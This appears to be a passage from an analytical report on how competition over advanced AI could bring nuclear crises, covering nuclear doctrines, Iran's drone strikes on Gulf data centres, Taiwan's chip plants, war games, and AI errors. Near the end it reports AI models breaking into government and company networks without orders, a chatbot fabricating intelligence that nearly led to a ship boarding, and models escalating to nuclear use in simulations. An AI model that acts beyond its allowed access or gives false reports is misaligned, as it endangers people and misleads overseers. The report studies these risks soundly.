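- the second Soviet threat to China in 1969, which brought China back to border talks

Three successes in ten threats are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so we can infer little from the average. The demands are more informative, because none of the ten threats was meant to make a country end a research or weapons programme on its own soil.

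*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed record. States that fear a nuclear threat and don't care enough about the dispute usually back out early. Those that remain are determined, so the size of the arsenals no longer predicts who will win, and the result depends on what the two sides do during the crisis. But when a threat comes as a surprise, the target hasn't yet taken the nuclear balance into account, and a state with a much larger arsenal can make it give in.

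If the United States raced for superintelligence despite years of public warnings about sabotage and war, it would probably be determined to continue under a nuclear threat. A president who had never imagined a nuclear crisis over AI might be easier to intimidate. But China has only about a sixth as many usable warheads as the United States, so a surprise threat from Beijing would work mainly by showing how much China cared about stopping the project.

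### What the nuclear powers have declared

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of any government making an official nuclear threat over AI. Hu Xijin's remarks about firing missiles at the American mainland were not official. The published nuclear policies of Russia, the United States and China don't list an AI breakthrough as a reason to use nuclear weapons.

Russia's policy is the most permissive of nuclear threats that could be used against a rival's AI project. The doctrine that Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024 allows nuclear use in response to a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It also allows nuclear use if an enemy acts against important state or military sites whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response, or if Russia has reliable warning that large numbers of aircraft, missiles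 or drones are crossing its border.

Hacking a commercial data centre would not meet any of these conditions, but a mass air raid could, whatever its target. Sabotage of computers that Russia's nuclear forces rely on might also qualify, since the clause about important sites isn't limited to physical attacks. An American AI breakthrough would not qualify, because the doctrine requires a hostile act. Moscow could still stretch the wording if it thought American AI was about to disarm Russia, and Katzke and Futerman note that Russian military planners have suggested limited nuclear strikes.

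Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine are a recent comparison. In the first years of the war, they didn't stop Western governments from arming Ukraine, though NATO kept its own troops out of the fighting. That fits the view that nuclear threats deter better than they compel, but NATO might have stayed out anyway.

The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, from Donald Trump's first term, said that a significant "non-nuclear strategic attack" could justify a nuclear response, and its examples included attacks on civilian infrastructure and nuclear command systems. Joe Biden's 2022 review referred more narrowly to a small range of non-nuclear attacks with very serious consequences.

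A strike that destroyed most American AI infrastructure might fit either description, especially if it also caused blackouts or killed many people. The loss of one or two data centres almost certainly wouldn't. A Chinese breakthrough isn't an attack, so neither review would cover it. But both reviews leave the decision to the president, who could interpret them more broadly in a crisis.

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons, under any circumstances. Taken literally, the pledge rules out a nuclear response to a conventional strike on China's data centres, and it makes a nuclear threat to stop an American project a bluff. Katzke and Futerman say that China's nuclear build-up has cast some doubt on the pledge. China could also abandon it. Abandoning it during an AI crisis would strongly signal how much was at stake, and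 would frighten other countries as well as the United States.

| | Attack on its AI infrastructure | Rival's AI breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Covered if it threatens the state or nuclear retaliation, or is part of a mass air attack | Not covered |
| United States | Possibly covered if the consequences are extreme | Not covered |
| China | Not covered unless the attack is nuclear | Not covered |

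Russia has the least to lose from a halt to AI development, and it also has the most permissive nuclear policy. It could try to stop both American and Chinese projects without giving up much AI development of its own. But it would have difficulty persuading either government that it was willing to risk the destruction of Moscow to stop a foreign AI project.

### Should the United States declare a policy on attacks against AI?

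American nuclear policy doesn't specify how the United States would respond in the more likely event that a foreign state stole a model or sabotaged a laboratory. In July 2026, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues called for a national deterrence strategy to fill this gap in *AI Security Priorities*. They consulted more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society. Their summary table ranks such a strategy as the most important priority in AI security, but the heading of the section about it ranks it tenth.

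Gekker and colleagues argue that private companies own most of the best AI, and that the government has made no clear commitment to protect it. Foreign governments may therefore expect to get away with an attack. Gekker and colleagues suggest responding with economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, and do not mention nuclear retaliation. They want a detailed, largely secret internal policy and a short public statement that is deliberately less specific. No government office is responsible for producing either.

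They also discuss drawbacks. The United States can usually work out who carried out a major cyberattack but has more trouble proving it in public, so it would need to decide in advance when to act on disputed evidence. Rigid promises could force it to escalate. Publicly naming certain AI systems as strategic assets might also show enemies which ones are valuable and poorly protected.

A declared policy of this kind would probably be most useful against theft and minor sabotage, where a rival is weighing ordinary gains against ordinary penalties. Sanctions would do much less to deter a government that expected to lose its independence. A nuclear threat might be serious enough to outweigh that fear, but few people would believe that an American president would start a nuclear war over a wrecked data centre. A more believable policy would promise a response in proportion to the damage and leave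 open what would happen after an attack that killed many people or affected nuclear forces.

A US policy of punishing all sabotage severely would conflict with MAIM, which relies on rivals being able to sabotage dangerous projects without starting a war. If the United States adopted this policy while widening its lead, a frightened rival would have fewer limited ways to respond and might come to see threatening nuclear war as the only way to be taken seriously.

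## How fighting over data centres and chip plants could start and spread

Iran had already attacked American-owned data centres in the Gulf when CNAS proposed in August 2026 that Washington study strikes on Chinese ones. Iran was fighting a regional war, not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, but its attacks are the best evidence so far of what happens when a state bombs commercial data centres. In a clash between the United States and China, losing data centres would matter less than the danger of attacks spreading to radars, bases and command systems that nuclear forces also use. Fighting could also start over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

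### What Iran hit in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS said the strikes caused structural damage, cut power and, in some places, led to water damage from firefighting, according to *Iran’s revenge*, an Associated Press report (Chan, 2026).

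AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", all within 100 kilometres of each other, so that the others can take over if one fails. This works well for a fire or a flood, but the drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware. Its article, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies. Kahn (2026) reported outages in banking and payment services. Chan described the disruption as local and limited, and AWS told customers to move their work to other regions.

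The physical damage lasted much longer. In September, Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that AWS could not recover data held only in one of the UAE zones and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had restored their operations elsewhere long before then.

By mid-March, the UAE's air defences had intercepted more than 1,500 drones and nearly 300 missiles, according to L'Orient Today's *Dubai building hit by debris from attack* (2026). If those 1,500 were 95% of the drones Iran sent, about 80 got through, and a data centre's guards and fences can't stop drones.

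On 11 March a strike hit Bank Sepah, an Iranian state bank that pays the armed forces. The Jerusalem Post reported that the target was the bank's data centre, while Reuters' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026) cited an Iranian news agency that described it as an administrative building. Iran blamed the United States and Israel, and said they were "forcing our hand" to attack economic targets. That day it threatened banks and technology companies across the region, including Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir, according to Stratfor's *MENA* (2026).

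Two days later, a drone damaged a building in Dubai's financial centre (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Iran could call this retaliation in kind, but it had hit Amazon's data centres ten days before the strike on the bank. Each side could therefore say that the other had attacked civilian computers first.

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) went further on 31 March. It accused American technology companies of helping to find people to assassinate, named 18 companies as targets, and threatened to hit one facility for every further assassination in Iran. bne IntelliNews lists Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and the Emirati AI company G42 among them. Amazon was not on the list, but its Bahrain operation was reportedly damaged again the next day (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*).

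It was often hard to tell what had happened. The IRGC said it had struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but the city's authorities denied it, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran Claims Oracle Strike in UAE as Dubai Attack Fears Escalate*. On 4 April the authorities said that debris from an interception had fallen on the front of Oracle's building, injuring no one, The Tribune's *UAE* reported. Writing for the Modern War Institute, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College count this as an attack that damaged a data centre, but the public evidence supports only the authorities' account. In a crisis between nuclear powers, leaders might have to decide how to respond while reports still conflicted in this way.

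In the last major threat, Iran tried to protect its own infrastructure by threatening an AI project. TNW's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that an IRGC officer promised the "complete and utter annihilation" of Stargate, OpenAI's $30 billion campus in Abu Dhabi, if the United States attacked Iran's civilian infrastructure. Ynet's *Iran targets OpenAI’s $30B UAE data center, threatens ‘total destruction’ in warning* reported that the UAE prepared air defences around the site. A ceasefire followed within days, but so much else was happening at the time that nobody outside the two governments can say whether the threat affected American decisions.

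The IRGC said it chose the Amazon sites because they supported enemy military and intelligence work, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). Vogt and Kollars think Iran also wanted to punish American companies and their local customers, and to threaten worse harm. Soliman argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (2026) that Iran tried and failed to make people hesitate about the UAE's AI plans. Vogt and Kollars likewise note that investors are still funding very large data centres in Saudi Arabia and Oman.

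### What carries over to the United States and China

The Gulf attacks are weak evidence about a war between nuclear powers. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and two much stronger countries were already bombing it, so it risked relatively little by adding data centres to its targets. It also hit sites in small neighbouring states a few hundred kilometres away, not on American soil. A Chinese or American leader who bombed the other country's data centres would be starting a war with a nuclear power.

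Iran's aims also differed from those of a government trying to stop an AGI project. Iran wanted to harm its opponents, and it could do that by damaging any well-known building. Stopping an AGI project would mean keeping a whole industry from recovering, which would take many more strikes.

The attacks make it harder to argue that commercial data centres are off limits. Military planners have now seen a state attack them and say openly that it did so because they helped its enemy fight. They have also seen a few cheap drones close a site for six months. That probably makes similar attacks more likely in other regional wars, and in a war between major powers already under way for other reasons. The attacks are much weaker evidence that a major power would start such a war by striking data centres.

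### From a data centre to a nuclear alert

Suppose American aircraft bomb several data centres in northern China because the US government believes that a project there is close to building AGI. China could not easily respond in kind, because it has few conventional missiles that could reach American data centres. It would have to hack them, attack something closer, or do nothing.

American-owned data centres in Asia could be one target. Vogt and Kollars point to Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore where both American and Chinese companies have built heavily. They find it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia, but think China might press the Malaysian government to deny American companies access. China might also try to restrict the flow of data from Johor to Singapore, which gives the US military logistical support.

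China could also fire missiles at American bases in Guam or Japan. That would kill American troops in response to a raid that might have killed only a few technicians, and it could bring Japan into the war. The Pentagon has said that China may be exploring conventional missiles with intercontinental range, which would let it hit a similar target in the United States instead. But American satellites couldn't tell a conventional warhead from a nuclear one in flight, so the United States could mistake a reply meant to be proportionate for the start of a nuclear war.

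China encourages companies to build data centres inland, where electricity is cheap, including in Inner Mongolia and Gansu, two regions where it has also built large fields of missile silos. A few American stealth bombers might slip past the air defences on the way to the data centres, but a campaign against dozens of sites would probably have to destroy radars, missile batteries and command posts to clear a path. China's leaders could see those strikes as preparation for an attack on the silos.

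The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge examined a similar danger in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), which does not discuss AI. She argued that an American conventional campaign could damage so much of what protects or controls China's nuclear forces that Chinese leaders might think the United States was trying to disarm them. They might then use nuclear weapons even if that was not the American aim.

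James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment has done the most to explain how this could happen. He uses the term entanglement for the ways in which nuclear and non-nuclear forces depend on or threaten each other. For example, American early-warning satellites detect nuclear missiles, but they also help defend ships and bases against conventional ones. China would therefore have a good military reason to attack them in a purely conventional war. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), Acton described three ways such an attack could lead to nuclear use:

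- **Misinterpreted warning:** The Americans might think China had blinded the satellites because it was about to launch a nuclear attack.
- **A closing window for damage limitation:** They might judge the attack correctly but worry that they were losing the sensors they would need to find and intercept Chinese nuclear weapons, and so feel pressure to act while those sensors still worked.
- **Crisis instability:** The country under attack might fear that it would soon be unable to retaliate, and so threaten or use its nuclear weapons early.

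Only the first of these requires leaders to misunderstand what their enemy intends. In the other two, they could understand it correctly and still be frightened by what they had lost.

Conventional and nuclear weapons can be entangled as well. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead. It can reach Guam, so American forces would want to destroy DF-26 launchers early in a war. They could easily destroy some nuclear missiles along with the conventional ones, and China might not believe this was an accident.

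Data centres are clearly important to conventional forces. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion, and CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes how Ukraine has relied on companies such as Microsoft, Palantir and SpaceX. The retired American general David Deptula argues that data infrastructure will be key to connecting the Pentagon's weapons (Ma, 2026). Defense.info points out that when a company runs military and civilian work in the same building, it gives an enemy a legal argument for attacking that building.

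There is no public evidence that either country runs its nuclear command network from commercial data centres, and both have strong reasons not to. Losing an Amazon site should therefore do little direct harm to America's ability to retaliate, though that could change if armed forces came to rely on commercial AI to analyse early-warning data. For now, nuclear danger would more plausibly come from attacks on radars, satellites and missile launchers, which the two sides would strike to reach the data centres or in revenge for losing them.

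A government planning a raid could easily underestimate the danger if it considered each step separately. Suppose it estimates a 40% chance of military retaliation, a 30% chance that the fighting then spreads to bases and air defences, a 30% chance that this wider fighting damages nuclear systems, and a 15% chance that someone then uses a nuclear weapon. Multiplying these gives about a 0.5% chance of nuclear use. If the true chance at each step is twice as high, the result is 8.6%, which is 16 times the government's estimate and above the 6.5% limit at which attacking stopped being worthwhile in the earlier bargaining example.

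The numbers are invented. Either side can stop escalating at any step, and both would badly want to. In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought for four days with aircraft, drones and missiles. India hit several Pakistani air bases, including one close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The two countries then accepted a ceasefire, and neither used a nuclear weapon.

That is encouraging, but India wasn't trying to take away anything Pakistan thought it needed to survive. In *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel found that Chinese strategists tend to think a conventional war with the United States is unlikely to become nuclear. This confidence might make Chinese leaders slower to use nuclear weapons, but it might also make them take more risks with conventional ones and leave them less prepared for an American mistake.

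### The stability-instability paradox

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder pointed out a drawback of stable nuclear deterrence. If both sides are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to start a small conventional one. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. A common example is the Kargil war of 1999, when Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides Kashmir a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons. India drove them back but kept its aircraft on its own side of the line.

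Katzke and Futerman rely on a version of the paradox when they suggest that a rival might risk a limited attack on American AI infrastructure. But the victim may reason the same way and retaliate more strongly than the attacker expected.

A raid on data centres may look fairly safe if both sides' nuclear arsenals are secure, but then there is less reason to fear AI. If AI is about to make it possible to disarm one of those arsenals, there is much more reason to attack, but a small war is also far more likely to turn nuclear. Anyone who assumes both a strong motive and a low risk of escalation needs to explain how they could occur together.

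The two governments could interpret the same raid differently. Washington might be sure that it had no intention of disarming China and expect a limited raid to stay limited, while Beijing, already afraid for its missiles, might treat the raid as the start of a disarming strike.

This mismatch is probably more dangerous than either belief on its own. Rendall and colleagues add that one side might not know that an enemy cyberattack had compromised its forces, so both sides might go to war expecting to do well.

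### Taiwan's chip plants

Taiwan is a more likely place for a war to start, because China claims the island and threatens to use force. In a 2024 study, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Boston Consulting Group estimated that Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity for the most advanced processors in 2022, with South Korea holding the rest. They expected Taiwan's share to fall to 47% by 2032. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) began making advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024, so Taiwan's share is probably below 69% now. But TSMC still makes nearly all the leading American AI chips, most of them in Taiwan.

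Many people think this dependence helps keep the peace. They call the plants a "silicon shield" because China would hurt its own economy by stopping them and the United States has a strong reason to defend them. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or a tenth of its output, and cut China's output by nearly 17% in the first year.

Taiwan's chip industry gives it only limited protection from attack. China's claim to the island is decades older than the chip industry, and its leaders might accept a severe recession to take control of it. They might also attack if they thought Taiwan was about to declare independence, whatever happened to the plants.

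AI could give China new reasons to act against Taiwan. Taiwan's chip plants would be the greatest prize, but also the hardest to capture in working order, since they depend on foreign parts and engineers. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most important chipmaking machines, could disable them remotely. Vogt and Kollars point out that Taiwan is also building AI data centres in the south, far from the ports and beaches around Taipei where most invasion scenarios focus. China might want to seize these data centres intact as well.

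A blockade would be easier, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and chip plants need a great deal of electricity. For *Lights Out?* (2025), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran 26 war games of a Chinese blockade and found that energy was Taiwan's weakest point, with natural gas running out in about ten days. China could therefore stop the plants without hitting them, and let them restart if it got what it wanted.

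American export controls widen the American lead, which gives China a reason to act sooner, much as the 1941 oil embargo did for Japan. They also reduce what China would lose if Taiwan's chip plants closed. The controls cover chips that TSMC makes with American technology, and TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. If China can't buy Taiwan's best AI chips, destroying the plants would hurt American AI more than Chinese AI. China would still lose the many ordinary Taiwanese chips that go into its cars, phones and machinery.

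A simple example shows how much China might gain in the AI race if Taiwan's chip plants stopped running. It starts from Dan Wang's estimate of a sevenfold American lead in computing power. With the plants running, the example assumes that American capacity doubles every year and Chinese capacity grows by half. Without them, it assumes that each country adds only what it can get elsewhere, which is 1 unit a year for the United States and 0.4 for China.

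| | American lead with the plants running | American lead with the plants closed |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 7 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| After one year | 9 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| After two years | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| After three years | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Closing the plants stops the supply of new chips but leaves the existing ones running. It would do little against an American project a few months from superintelligence, which would already have its chips. It makes more sense for a government that expects a long race. Even then, China would be well behind after three years, despite having fought a war.

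Some Chinese and American commentators have discussed seizing or destroying Taiwan's chip plants. In 2022 Chen Wenling, the chief economist of a Chinese government-linked think tank, said that China must seize TSMC if the United States imposed sanctions like those on Russia. In the American paper *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own plants if China invaded. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to President Trump, said in 2023 that the United States would never let the plants fall into Chinese hands.

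The threat to destroy the chip plants would deter China only if it wanted them for itself. If China mainly wanted to keep the United States from using them, destroying them would achieve that aim. Export controls make this second motive more plausible.

On balance, AI probably adds to the danger of war over Taiwan but is not a sufficient reason for one. It matters more to when an attack might come and whether the United States would fight. An American president who thought Taiwan's chips would decide the future balance of power would find it much harder to stay out.

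### War games over Taiwan

Governments and think tanks use war games, in which people play the leaders on each side, to explore decisions that have no close precedent. For *Confronting Armageddon*, which CSIS published in December 2024, Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham added nuclear weapons to an existing game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and ran it 15 times with teams playing the United States and China.

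The Chinese players were under the most pressure to gamble on nuclear weapons when the invasion was failing and they feared that defeat could threaten the Communist Party's rule. American diplomacy did more to prevent nuclear use than American nuclear threats, because it gave China a way to stop without humiliation. The United States could achieve a good outcome but not total victory, and some games ended in a large nuclear exchange.

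*Dangerous Straits* (2022) describes an earlier game that CNAS ran with NBC News, in which members of Congress, former officials and other specialists played out a war in 2027. Neither side won quickly, and the Chinese team eventually exploded a nuclear weapon off Hawaii as a warning, despite China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

Neither game was about AI, so they can't show whether a chip shortage or a feared breakthrough would start a war. But they suggest that once a war over Taiwan had begun, its original cause might matter less than which side was losing. The CSIS result is also a reason to worry about American success, because an American force that used AI to defeat an invasion very quickly could put Chinese leaders in the position in which the players were most tempted to use nuclear weapons.

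The games can't be used to estimate how likely any of this is, because fifteen runs are too few and they share the same designers and many of the same rules. The players also knew that nobody would die, so some may have escalated out of curiosity. Others may have held back because they didn't want colleagues to see them start a nuclear war.

### Games of a race to advanced AI

Players in a different game, *Intelligence Rising*, did compete over AI itself. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues helped design and run this role-playing game. Their 2024 paper, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, looks back on 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024, which totalled almost 200 hours of play.

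Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two large technology companies. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, such as a treaty, a spying operation or a blockade, and decides how to spend its research effort. It can keep either choice secret. The teams choose without knowing the others' choices, and a facilitator then decides what happens, often with dice. Research leads through four levels to "radically transformative AI", which in the game means either AGI or a collection of AI services with similar abilities.

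In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from reaching that final level. The attacker was usually a government allied with one of its own companies. Attacks were often digital. In one example, China and the Chinese company Tencent hacked Alphabet, Google's parent company, to halt its project or steal the technology. Players also fought with conventional forces, and in a few games they used nuclear weapons.

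Military force seldom played a major part before the end of the game. When it did, the cause was usually Taiwan or a naval blockade of China. In about a third of the most recent games, the Chinese team seized TSMC's plants, mainly to get computing power. This set American companies back significantly and sometimes helped China, if the plants could be restarted. Losing the chips slowed AI progress but did not stop it, and it made the teams trust each other less.

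Fighting never improved the outcome in the games. It destroyed data centres, deprived the world of researchers and safety work, and gave the survivors a reason to deploy their AI in a hurry. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that running the games made them much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. They came to think that a losing state would feel justified in attacking unless it already had a treaty protecting its independence. But in the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop AI together, players often secretly broke it.

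Building up military power was often less destabilising than building up hacking power, perhaps because rivals could see the military build-up. That supports the idea that hidden progress is especially frightening, but much of the effect may have come from rules that let teams keep their actions secret.

The players' behaviour is a poor forecast of what governments would do. Most players were young, educated and from Europe or North America, and at least 39 of the 43 sessions included someone working in AI or training to do so. All five conference sessions took place at events of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about dangerous AI. Americans and Europeans often played Chinese leaders, with no way to check whether they played them well.

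The rules also push players towards conflict. The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, and teams could win by building up military power, cyber power or "soft power", meaning influence without force. The game also ends at the final level of AI, so a player who is about to lose on the last turn has little reason not to attack. Unlike a real Chinese or American leader, the player doesn't have to live with the consequences.

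The record is also incomplete, because facilitators filled in a standard form for only 17 of the 43 games. The three facilitators who supplied the findings had designed the game themselves. "Quite a few" could mean eight games or twenty, so the games don't give a reliable rate of attack.

Still, the sessions are useful for finding moves that theorists might overlook. The attackers usually started with hacking and theft, which fits the view that a lagging state would try less drastic options before bombing. The players also went after Taiwan's chip plants to gain computing power well before the race was decided, when a real seizure or blockade would also have time to make a difference.

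## How faulty AI output could start or worsen a crisis

A government's own AI could also mislead it. In spring 2026, American forces apparently headed towards a Chinese ship because of misleading output from their own AI.

### The Chinese ship

During the war with Iran, the US military circulated an intelligence report claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

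The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command, which runs America's commando forces. The command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had supplied intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, and the analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard intelligence report format, which commanders are used to trusting.

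The military prepared to board the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were getting ready, and the other two said that aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and called everything off. (The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst at the command with finding the error, but the other accounts mention an analyst only as the person who made it.)

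This account depends on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). Some of the sources may have wanted to slow the Pentagon's adoption of AI, but all four gave CNN much the same outline, so the basic story is fairly credible.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. That makes it hard to judge how bad the error was. Many industrial parts have both ordinary and nuclear uses, and a chatbot that confused the two would have made a mistake that people also make, but inventing the cargo would be much worse.

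The reason officials took a second look also matters. If they always check the underlying intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, the safeguard worked, though very late. If someone only happened to be suspicious that day, the next error might get through. CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

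### Did it "almost start a war"?

One of CNN's sources said so. Biddle (2026) went further in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writing that the incident could have led to human extinction.

A very similar incident in 1993 suggests otherwise. The United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, citing a manifest that the CIA had obtained. American warships and aircraft followed it, and Washington pressed countries in the region not to let it dock. After more than three weeks at sea, the ship went to a Saudi port, where a joint Saudi and American team searched it and found no such ingredients. China demanded an apology but never got one. The affair caused lasting resentment, but neither side fired a shot.

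China has also refrained from using force after worse incidents. In 1999 an American bomber hit China's embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists, which the United States called a targeting mistake. Two years later a Chinese fighter pilot died in a collision with an American spy plane. China protested furiously both times.

More recent seizures have caused even less trouble. In November 2025 American commandos boarded a ship sailing from China to Iran, took its military cargo and let it continue, according to Ward's *Did US forces raid ship headed to Iran from China*. The following April, American forces fired on and seized an Iranian-flagged ship that Iran's military said had come from China. Beijing expressed "concern" and urged everyone to respect the ceasefire, according to Reuters' *China voices concern over US seizure of Iranian cargo ship* (2026). But neither ship was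 clearly Chinese, so these cases are weaker evidence than the *Yinhe* case.

A boarding in 2026 would have been riskier than the standoff in 1993. China's navy is far stronger now and has kept warships near the Gulf of Aden since 2008. The United States was also at war in the region. If the crew had resisted, or a Chinese warship had come to help, people might have died. A war would still have required Beijing to retaliate rather than protest, and Washington to hit back.

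The boarding would therefore probably have caused a serious diplomatic row, as The Maritime Executive also concluded. The same mistake would be much more dangerous during a blockade of Taiwan, when both navies would already expect to fight.

Intelligence agencies can be wrong about a Chinese ship without AI, as the *Yinhe* case shows. But the 1993 dispute lasted weeks, which left time for denials and an inspection, whereas in 2026 aircraft were in the air before anyone had found the source of the claim. AI lets a single analyst produce a finished report quickly and with little help, so fewer colleagues may ask where a claim came from.

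### An intrusion that nobody ordered

An AI model can also take a hostile-looking action itself. In late September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the public learned that an OpenAI model had broken into Australian government servers. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the breach had happened in June and affected a government website. Biddle groups the breach with cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic models unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during routine internal tests.

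Cory Alpert, in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), argued that the breach raised for the first time the prospect of AI causing hostile acts without a political decision. But governments have mistaken unofficial hacking for an enemy attack before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, intruders got into many American military computers. Some of the traffic came through the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. The intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been coaching them.

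Australia is an American ally, and the public learned of the breach months after it happened. Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, an American company's model broke into a Chinese military network while trying to complete a test. Chinese investigators might find an American model working from an American data centre and looking for passwords. They couldn't easily tell whether the break-in was meant for spying or for disabling the network, because both require access first. If the network also carried data from early-warning radars, they might fear that an attack was about to begin.

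The US government would say, truthfully, that a company's test had gone wrong, but it might say the same after a deliberate attack.

As with the signs of a breakthrough, the right conclusion depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. The table uses invented figures for a case in which the two kinds of intrusion leave the same traces.

| | Monthly chance of a deliberate American intrusion | Monthly chance of a stray AI intrusion | Chance that a given intrusion is deliberate |
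|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet month | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| Crisis | 20% | 1% | 95% |
| Crisis, with stray intrusions more common | 20% | 5% | 80% |

During a crisis, China would be right to suspect an attack even if this particular intrusion was an accident. Suppose the company handed over records that were ten times as likely to exist if the intrusion was a mistake as if it was an attack. That would lower the probability of an attack only from 95% to 67%. As the last row shows, each accident is less alarming when accidents are more common, but a real attacker can also more plausibly claim that an intrusion was a mistake.

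The traces might not point to the right country. Schuler reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had stopped an Iran-linked user from compiling targeting material on US naval forces with its Claude models. The user also had Claude research weaknesses in ships' communications equipment. A government that found an American model in its network would therefore have to consider that third countries or criminals, as well as the United States, might be using it.

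Major powers have tolerated much hacking. In 2015, the United States blamed Chinese hackers for stealing the personnel records of more than 21 million people but did not use force. A stray intrusion is therefore unlikely to start a war outside a crisis. It would be most dangerous if it damaged a warning or command system while both militaries were on alert, because the victim might disperse its missiles or strike back before it finished investigating.

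### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, a study of how language models behave when they play national leaders in a nuclear crisis. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

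Each of two models led a fictional nuclear power. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then announced its intentions and separately chose an action, so it could bluff. The actions ranged from surrender through diplomacy, conventional fighting and nuclear threats to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes escalated an action beyond what the model had chosen, to imitate the accidents of a real war. Some games had a deadline and others were open-ended.

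In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, one meant for military targets on or near the battlefield. About three-quarters of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack, but all-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever surrendered or gave in completely, although some reduced the violence for a time. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it faced defeat by a deadline.

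In an earlier study from January 2024, now mainly of historical interest, Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution and her colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama-2 Chat in fictional crises resembling Russia's invasion of Ukraine or China's threat to Taiwan. Almost all the models tended to escalate, sometimes as far as launching nuclear weapons, according to Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*. Most of the nuclear strikes came from GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to be safer and more helpful.

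Payne's models were far more capable than those five, so better reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee restraint. But the two studies had different rules, so the higher rate of nuclear use doesn't show that models have become more warlike. In the 2024 study, eight simulated countries interacted and some runs began without a crisis, whereas Payne put two nuclear powers in direct confrontation from the start.

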